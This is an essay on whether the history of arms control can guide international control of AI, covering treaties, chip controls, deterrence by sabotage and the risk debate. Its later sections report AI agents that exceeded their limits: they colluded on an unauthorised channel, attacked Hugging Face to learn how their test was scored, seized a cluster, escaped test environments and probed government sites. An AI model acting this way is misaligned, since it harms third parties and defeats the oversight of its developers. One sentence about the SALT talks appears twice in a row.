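Scharre and Lamberth look for a more general pattern in 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. By their ratings, six failed, three were short-lived, and three collapsed after the Cold War. Whether armies obeyed three of the ancient rules is unknown. The other 29 succeeded at least in part.

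Whether arms control succeeds seems to depend on how much states want it and how practical it is. States weigh a weapon's military value against the suffering or instability it causes, and military value usually matters more. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, but governments have mostly given up gas and kept nuclear weapons, because gas rarely wins wars. Control is more practical when the rule is clear, states are able to obey it and can check whether others do, and fewer countries have to agree. A treaty's legal status seems to matter very little, which fits the history of SALT II.

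A complete ban tends to last longer than a rule about when armies may use a weapon. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) uses the bombing of cities as its main example. Britain and Germany both avoided it at the start of the Second World War. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint ended. The paper also cites a study of 48 wars by the political scientist James Morrow, who found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

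Technical definitions cause trouble when the technology is new. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters on the ground, which the ban did not cover. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend defining a new weapon by its purpose. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers does this by covering lasers designed to blind people permanently, whatever their power. That advice is hard to apply to AI training, because the purpose of a training run is much harder to see than its size. But a limit on size, such as 10²⁴ operations, is the kind of technical definition that engineers get around.

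The choice of cases makes the record look better than it was. Nearly all 44 cases in Scharre and Lamberth's table are rules that somebody adopted or observed. The table omits the air plans of 1932 and 1933 and the Baruch Plan. Of the 41 cases with a known outcome, 29 (71%) succeeded at least in part. If governments had discussed and dropped twenty comparable proposals, including them would lower the share to 48%. The cases are therefore better evidence of why agreements last than of why governments reach them. The table also needs updating, because it rates the whole series of strategic treaties from SALT I to New START a success.

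### Whether the failed plans fit

The table below gives rough ratings on the main conditions for the two failed plans, SALT I, and the limit on AI training in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Condition | Air plans, 1932–33 | Atomic plans, 1946 | SALT I, 1972 | Limit on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value of what states give up | High | Very high | Low | Possibly very high |
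| Clear rule | No | Yes for mines and plants, no for fuel | Yes | Yes, but it erodes |
| States can check it from outside | Partly | No | Yes | Only at large sites |
| States whose consent is essential | Every major air power | Two | Two | Two at first, then more |

The atomic plans fit the pattern. Only two countries really had to agree, but each would have given up the most valuable weapon in the world, or the chance to build it, and neither could check the other without inspectors. SALT I succeeded in limiting the same weapon because by 1972 both sides had far more missiles than they needed, and neither had to give up its ability to destroy the other.

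In a work that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues make a similar point about the NPT. They think it became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

Aviation fits less well. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that aircraft controls might have worked if states had tried to ban bombers entirely instead of regulating their use. But governments did discuss abolishing military aircraft at Geneva, and they could not agree because airliners would have remained. Scharre and Lamberth also write that a ban could succeed without limits on civilian aircraft. That may be true of a ban on bombing certain targets, but the French government of 1932 did not think it was true of a ban on bombers.

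By 1990, aircraft had improved so much that no airliner could do a modern bomber's job. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed that year, therefore ignored airliners and allowed NATO and the Soviet bloc 6,800 combat aircraft each. The treaty lasted until Russia suspended its participation in 2007. The line between dangerous and harmless AI might also become clearer with time, but so far the same models have been used for both dangerous and harmless purposes.

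### How AI differs from the bomb and the aeroplane

Governments built the atomic bomb, but companies build AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025), a review of Zaidi's history and two other books, cites a count in which industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models of 2022. Chesterman thinks the divide between public and private power may matter more than the one between East and West, and notes that organisations like the UN often resist giving companies a direct role.

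Private ownership makes control harder but does not rule it out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors visit commercial chemical plants more than two hundred times in a normal year. The chemical industry supported the convention and helped design the inspections. But American drug companies opposed routine visits under the biological protocol, because a visitor might learn about a valuable microbe or process. AI companies are more like the drug companies, since much of their advantage is know-how that a visitor could learn.

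AI also has far more uses than any weapon. Scharre and Lamberth compare a rule of "no AI" to a nineteenth-century agreement on "no industrialization". They point out that states banned particular products of industry, such as poison gas, without restricting chemistry, and they expect that states could ban particular military uses of AI in the same way. This precedent is much more encouraging for a treaty on autonomous weapons, for example, than for a limit on training, which would restrict the general technology to prevent one result.

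Software is easy to copy and change. Nuclear secrets leaked too, and Toby Ord, another researcher in Hatz's review, expects key AI ideas to leak about as fast, even under security like Los Alamos's. But a spy who stole a bomb design still needed plutonium, whereas stolen or published model weights are ready to run. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing hardware, concede that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

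Lamberth and Scharre note that an inspected government can also update its software after the inspectors leave. Updating software is far quicker than building a missile. They suggest devices that would monitor the software continuously and report any change. But if a government improved its software just before a war, the report might persuade its enemies that it was breaking the treaty.

The danger from AI is harder to see and measure than the danger from nuclear weapons. An American and a Russian get the same reading from a neutron detector, and both know what it means. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable test would reveal harmful AI behaviour in advance, and that methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to settle an argument between experts.

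There has also been no AI disaster on the scale of Hiroshima. Several of the works that Hatz reviews give this as a reason to expect less agreement about the danger than there was in 1945. Governments have banned some weapons before anyone used them, including blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed, but militaries had little need for either. But the lack of a disaster may matter less than these researchers think, because the 1946 negotiations failed even though everyone had seen what the bomb could do.

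### Whether more AI is always worth having

SALT I and its successors could succeed because additional nuclear weapons added little value beyond a certain number. In 1968 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave Congress estimates of the damage that different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do to the Soviet Union.

| Warheads delivered | Share of population killed | Share of industry destroyed |
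|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

An attack with 1,600 warheads would have destroyed almost no more industry than one with 400. Since 400 were enough to deter any sane government, a country with thousands of warheads could accept a limit, or even a modest disadvantage, without much risk.

Nobody has drawn such a curve for AI, and it may have a different shape. A better model can help with research, weapons design, cyberattacks and developing the next model, so a country that is slightly ahead may expect its lead to grow. If so, each step forward is worth more than the last, and a limit at any level would make the leader give up a great deal. The curve might still flatten, because some military problems depend more on steel and fuel than on intelligence. But a government would have to know that it does before treating its extra capability as surplus,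 and no government knows this yet.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a source of the mutual vulnerability that AI otherwise lacks, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each power would expect its rivals to sabotage any project that seemed about to give it dominance. That might create an interest in restraint like the one the superpowers had by 1972. But a nuclear power can be fairly sure that some of its submarines would survive an attack, while a government relying on sabotage can only estimate whether it would work or whether it would notice a rival's project in time.

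### Treaties are slow

The SALT I talks took thirty months, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling at the rate METR reported in November, it would grow about 320-fold in thirty months. Missiles also changed during the SALT talks, which created the problem of multiple warheads, but their basic purpose stayed the same.

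Missiles changed too during the SALT talks, which is how the problem of multiple warheads arose, but their basic purpose stayed the same.

A treaty can let its members change technical rules without negotiating a new treaty, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its lists of chemicals. After Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok in England in March 2018, the members added that family of poisons to the lists. The change took effect in June 2020, which was quick for a treaty but still more than two years after the attack. The European Union has a faster process. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Commission can revise the training-compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full parliamentary vote. The United States and China would probably be slow to give an international body that much freedom.

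### Advantages AI has over uranium

The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than the supply of uranium turned out to be. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips. Prospectors found new uranium deposits within a few years of the Baruch Plan, but a new source of chips requires building a factory, which costs tens of billions of dollars.

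Governments have already used this concentration. In 2020 the United States cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American equipment to make them. Scharre and Lamberth warn that such controls push the excluded country to build its own chip industry, which would weaken the controls over time. China has been building its own industry. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium in one respect, because they are not radioactive.

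Negotiators can also limit chips, which they can see, instead of the AI systems they fear, much as Cold War treaties counted missiles and silos rather than warheads. A treaty could also borrow from SALT II's counting rule and treat every cluster wired for large-scale training as if it were training a forbidden model, unless the owner proved otherwise. In a study of nuclear verification that Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker concludes that states could reduce the difficulties of verifying an AI treaty to a level they have handled before, if they concentrate on chips and develop the methods in time.

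The United States and China could begin with an agreement between themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972. But such an agreement can become inadequate as other countries acquire what it restricts, as happened with the INF Treaty, which did not limit China's missiles. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, more countries will have to join.

The NPT's main bargain could be adapted for AI. Cullen O'Keefe's proposal "Chips for Peace", also in Hatz's review, would have a group of leading countries regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and withhold chips from countries that stay outside. The NPT shows that many governments will accept a second-class position if it brings them something useful and keeps their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons. But they resent the inequality, and India gave it as a reason for never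 signing.

### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Many writers think the nuclear comparison is misleading. The objections Hatz collects to an "IAEA for AI" include the agency's own trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development, and the difficulty of monitoring software that spreads widely. Some critics would rather combine parts of several institutions, such as the climate panel that summarises research for governments and the aviation agency that sets safety standards. Hatz offers a limited defence of the comparison: it supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps people avoid past mistakes, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, none of which requires AI to resemble a bomb closely. That is reasonable for concepts and proposals, but a mistake made in 1946 is a useful warning only if repeating it with AI would have similar effects.

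Chesterman's doubts are more political. He proposed an international AI agency in 2021, but by 2025 he saw no appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA. The UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact asked only for a proposal for a coordinating office. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, rates AI less favourable than past arms-control successes on most of eight dimensions. These ratings are one writer's judgement in a preliminary paper, though most of the differences described above support them.

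Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers to compare AI control with disease control. He argues that the incident channel agreed in September copies the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which suits weapons that a handful of states keep in known places under a chain of command. AI models spread more like an infection. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of the traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September, and American companies use them too. A fault in a popular model could therefore appear in many countries at once. Yang wants an early-warning system rather than a telephone line between two officials.

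The International Health Regulations, a disease-control treaty, require governments to notify the World Health Organization of a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The regulations have no penalties, and China shared information slowly in the first weeks of Covid-19. Even so, a duty to report would suit faults and accidents in AI models already in use, because most governments want to hear about those quickly. It would do less about a government or company deliberately building a more powerful model, because many more people expect to profit from AI than from an epidemic.

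## Whether international control of AI is needed

A duty to report faults is a modest measure. Whether governments need anything stronger depends on how dangerous advanced AI is, and on whether something other than an agreement could contain the danger. The argument for international control has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. No state or company can prevent this alone.
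3. Competition makes restraint unstable.
4. A workable agreement would be safer than none.

Few critics reject all four. Someone who doubts the first will probably favour ordinary regulation, while someone who doubts only the fourth may prefer to rely on threats.

### How likely a catastrophe is

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, mainly because they think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. Training sets a model's weights automatically, and nobody can reliably find a goal in the weights or put one there. Developers have not yet stopped current models from lying to users or cheating on tests. A far more capable system with the wrong goals might kill everyone, perhaps as a side effect of pursuing them. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome,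 such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% risk of extinction intolerable, and note that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such percentages mean very little. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that an insurer can count past car accidents, but no comparable record exists for AI. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the uncertainty about AI to be resolved in a similar way, because organisations hand over important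 decisions only after a system has proved reliable in less important ones. They say that if a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them instead, its makers would switch it off and redesign it.

They are right that 10% is an opinion rather than a measurement. But a risk nobody can measure could also be higher than people think. Some evidence from 2026 also counts against their account of how developers would find the faults.

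In July, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test they were taking. According to IFP, the agents also took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters, and Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute later reported similar but smaller incidents.

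In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that agents had found developer keys for Department of Education data and copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission to another site. The agents do not appear to have disclosed anything secret.

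The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so a policy of gradually trusting agents with more important work would not have protected the company. But the agents were trying to find out how a test was scored, which is much less serious than trying to take over the world, and they did little damage.

How much worse such faults could become depends partly on whether AI takes over the work of improving AI. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that a loop of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years. IFP finds the evidence mixed. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in a week or less, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. But as of August 2026, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in AI abilities overall.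 METR's later figures, from November, do show faster progress on software tasks.

Sceptics doubt that automating research would lead to an explosion of ability. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that one is not imminent. Narayanan, a leading sceptic, wrote in September that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster because people still do the parts of the job that are hard to specify. Even so, Narayanan (2026) limited the "normal technology" view in *What will be left for us to work on?* to a world without a break such as self-improvement. He also thinks a closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without human checks, would be a better target for regulation than training compute.

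Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, suspects that the debate is about the wrong thing. The first premise could hold without an explosion, since a model that helped someone make a dangerous virus could cause a catastrophe without improving itself. But an explosion would leave much less time to respond.

### Two earlier forecasts of disaster

People have predicted disaster from uncontrolled technology before. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that claims about superintelligence combine a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast and how far it will go. Interwar forecasts about bombing also combined these views, and they were much more accurate about direction than about speed.

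In 1937 British planners feared that a war with Germany would open with a "knock-out blow", a bombing campaign severe enough to force Britain to surrender within weeks. They assumed 600 tons of bombs a day for sixty days, and fifty casualties per ton:

600 × 60 × 50 = 1.8 million casualties,

about a third of them dead. The figure of fifty came from a small number of raids on London during the First World War. When Germany did bomb Britain heavily, from September 1940 to May 1941, it killed about 43,000 civilians. That was a fourteenth of the forecast, over a period four times as long. Germany had few heavy bombers, Britain had radar and fighters, and people in the bombed cities mostly carried on working.

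The forecasts look less mistaken when judged against the whole war. Bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain, at least 350,000 people in Germany and several hundred thousand in Japan. In May 1940 the Dutch army surrendered within a day of the bombing of Rotterdam, after Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht as well.

Fear of the knock-out blow also helped to prevent it. The fear gave Britain a reason to build radar stations and fighters, and to move about 1.5 million people out of the cities in September 1939. These defences required no agreement with Germany, which supports the case for preparing for dangerous AI rather than negotiating about it. But the same fear made British and French leaders more willing to give way to Hitler in 1938.

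The atomic case looks more favourable to critics of control. The plans of 1946 failed completely, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Without control, however, the nuclear powers had built up about 70,000 warheads by 1986, and they have exploded more than 2,000 bombs in tests. They also came close to disaster several times:

- In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of its arming sequence, and a single switch probably prevented an explosion.
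- In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to use it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
- In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

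Deterrence probably explains much of the restraint, since neither superpower could expect to survive a war it started. The later treaties also helped by limiting the number of nuclear states and making each side's forces easier to predict. Deterrence does not explain why the switch worked or why Petrov was sceptical, so luck also played a part.

Going 81 years without a nuclear war proves little about the risk of one, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose someone in 1945 thought the annual chance of nuclear war was equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 5%, and that it would stay constant.

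| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of getting through 81 years | Probability this rate is correct, given survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 67% |
| 1% | 44% | 32% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 1% |

Survival so far almost rules out the highest rate, but it is only about twice as likely at a rate of 0.1% a year as at 1%. The difference between those two rates matters because at 1% a year, a nuclear war within the next century is more likely than not. The evidence is also somewhat biased, because nobody would be left to observe the outcome of a war that killed everyone, but most nuclear wars would probably have left survivors.

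The history shows that failing to control a dangerous technology need not end in catastrophe. But it is a weaker guide to AI, because deterrence works on people who decide whether to use a weapon. A government that fears retaliation can decide not to launch its missiles, but nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack on Hugging Face.

### Whether one country could manage alone

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing stronger AI, the most advanced Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't restrain anyone else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want a worldwide halt.

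A common reply is that the leading country should stay ahead. Scher and colleagues cite two 2024 proposals of this kind, from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. President Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown. In September he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it leads China and intends to keep its lead, according to Condon.

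A lead could give developers time to make their systems safer. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. It estimates that tighter export controls could raise this to more than a hundred times, which would add several months to the US lead of eight months. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones might add another seven months. But IFP also says that the computing power needed for a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year, so dangerous abilities would eventually spread anyway. A longer lead also improves safety only if someone makes the leading companies use the time for that purpose, which Trump does not propose to do. A longer lead would not have prevented the July attack, which came from the leading country.

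Domestic law is better suited to that problem. The most capable developers are mostly American, so American courts could enforce rules on them today without new methods of verification. California and New York already require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. But IFP points out that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including incidents involving models used only by their own staff.

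American law would not bind Chinese developers, and American companies would complain that strict rules held them back. This may be tolerable for now, since rules for a few American companies would cover much of the most advanced work. The problem becomes more serious as other countries catch up, so the second premise will be stronger later than it is in 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put less effort into restricting AI and more into resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. The tools were free to everyone, including attackers, and defenders used them to find and fix flaws. To guard against biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor favor screening orders for synthetic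 DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

Scher and colleagues reply that defences often arrive too late. An attacker needs to find only one unpatched hospital, whereas a government has to protect all of them. IFP similarly argues that in biology, attackers mainly lack information, while defenders need factories, vaccines and equipment, which take time to produce. AI supplies information much faster than it builds factories. This is a good reason to start on defences early, but it also suggests they would not be enough against the worst attacks.

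### Whether competition defeats restraint

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Amodei, who two years earlier had argued for staying ahead.

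The letter's signatories ask for the ability to slow down but do not call for a pause. Anthropic had gone further in June, when two of its senior staff argued for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The signatories come from competing companies and want to be able to slow their own work, which counts against the suspicion that the leading companies want rules that would keep them in the lead.

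OpenAI's behaviour since then seems to contradict the claim that nobody will stop alone. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the first pause on 18 August, planned to last two weeks. The company then improved its security, but Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported that agents escaped from a supposedly secure test environment again in September. OpenAI announced a second pause in late September, which ended on 1 October. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in October it would no longer give its most advanced models internet access during training.

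These pauses show that a company can stop when it has an embarrassing and specific fault to fix. They delayed OpenAI by a few weeks at most, and it could resume as soon as it was satisfied with its own safeguards. Pausing for a year while rivals continued would be much harder.

Whether countries could restrain themselves depends on what they think they would win. Suppose that each of two countries values joint restraint at 70 and a race between them at 40. Holding back while the other races is worth 20. Racing while the other holds back is worth only 60, because the winner might lose control of its own AI. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

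70*q* + 20(1 − *q*) > 60*q* + 40(1 − *q*),

which requires *q* to be above two-thirds. Good verification might give each country that much confidence. But if a country values winning alone at 90, racing is better for it whatever its rival does, and verification makes no difference without a penalty or a reward. Trump's remarks suggest that his government is closer to the second case. The third premise is therefore sound for governments that expect to benefit from winning, and those are the hardest governments to bring into an agreement.

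### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people who fear a race expect even less from treaties. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that armed forces want the very abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification and a threat of force each side would carry on in secret. They also oppose a secret American project to build superintelligence first, because China could see its buildings by satellite and would have strong reason to attack it before it succeeded.

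"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, argues that the threat of mutual sabotage already discourages attempts to dominate other countries through AI. A government that feared a rival's project could begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training data or weights, and then openly launch cyberattacks on its power supply or cooling. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centre. Preventing such attacks would be very difficult, because burying a large data centre would take several extra years and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

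This kind of deterrence is attractive because no government has to sign anything. But governments that agreed to everything Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would be well on the way to an arms-control treaty. They would explain in advance which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They would also allow inspections, so that nobody sabotages a data centre that is only serving customers. AI inspectors might eventually examine a rival's code and report only whether the rival was building a forbidden model.

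*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the further problem that better AI may make computer systems harder to penetrate and spies easier to catch. If covert sabotage stopped working, a missile attack would be the only remaining threat, and the standoff would become much more dangerous.

If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead of Hugging Face, Chinese officials could easily have mistaken the accident for American sabotage and retaliated. Deterrence also does little to prevent accidents like this one, which began in a routine test rather than a bid for dominance.

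### The risks of control

International control also creates dangers, and the fourth premise fails if they are worse than the dangers it removes. One danger is that it concentrates power. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would require governments to track chips, monitor training and watch researchers, and they admit that a government could misuse all of this. They reply that the present course is worse, because as few as one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That reply is convincing only to people who expect someone to build a controllable superintelligence fairly soon, and for everyone else the new surveillance is the more immediate threat.

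Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restrictions would keep growing. If export controls failed, governments might ban the release of model weights, then require a license for each new model, then restrict where researchers could travel. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit encryption software because criminals could use it. It put export controls on the software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed most of the limits, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption. If the government had succeeded, the public would have lost a great deal and not known it.

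The benefits lost to a halt on AI could be very large. As an illustration, about 60 million people die each year. Suppose that stronger AI would eventually prevent 5% of those deaths, and that a halt delayed this by ten years. The delay would cost 30 million lives. If the alternative is a risk of extinction, the halt saves more lives than it costs as long as it reduces that risk by more than

30 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points.

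If the worst that could happen is a disaster that kills 100 million people, a halt has to reduce the risk by 30 percentage points to be justified. People disagree about a halt largely because they disagree about how bad the worst case could be. Those who take extinction seriously will accept almost any delay, while those who expect smaller disasters will accept very little. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that every number in such a calculation is a guess, and these numbers are. Part of the loss from a halt is also avoidable, because Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, which have many possible uses that nobody has developed yet.

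An agreement might also bind only the honest. The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme after it had promised to have none. Suppose that an open race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and an agreement that everyone keeps carries 2%. If one country cheats, the risk is 15%, because its secret project has no outside scrutiny and nobody else is prepared for the result. With a probability *c* of successful cheating, the agreement is safer than the race if

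2(1 − *c*) + 15*c* < 10,

or *c* below about 62%. Even a leaky agreement would then be worth having. But if a secret project carried a 50% risk, the agreement would be safer only with *c* below 17%, which would require very good inspection. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and abandoning the halt.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that countries relying on restrictions may neglect their other defences. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, dangerous abilities would spread suddenly to countries unprepared for them. This is a strong argument for building defences during any halt, though it does not show that the halt would be a mistake.

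### Preparing without deciding

IFP responded to the employees' letter with its plan to prepare first and impose limits only if necessary. It finds evidence that companies are getting closer to automating their research, but says the case for serious danger, and for pacing as the remedy, rests more on qualitative argument. It also warns that a government caught unprepared may respond crudely. New York, for instance, has paused permits for new hyperscale data centres, and IFP thinks such broad bans would delay useful applications along with dangerous research.

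IFP therefore favours measures that would do little harm if the danger turns out to be small and that do not penalise cautious companies or countries. It would give CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year, and set up a government-industry consortium to develop verification. By some optimistic counts, barely fifty people worldwide work on the technical side of verification. Until verification methods improve, IFP says, "pacing" could in practice mean stopping, because inspectors would have no reliable way to permit some kinds of work and forbid others.

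Narayanan and Kapoor support several similar measures, including incident reports, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and more international cooperation, because these would help whether or not superintelligence is possible. They disagree with supporters of international control about the release of model weights, which they would cautiously encourage because it spreads power and helps defenders. They concede, however, that it could make a superintelligence harder to contain.

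The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk and to share some information about AI risks. The United States rejects international control. China supports a central role for the UN but hasn't said what limits it would accept at home. Neither government has publicly said what evidence of danger would persuade it to slow down.
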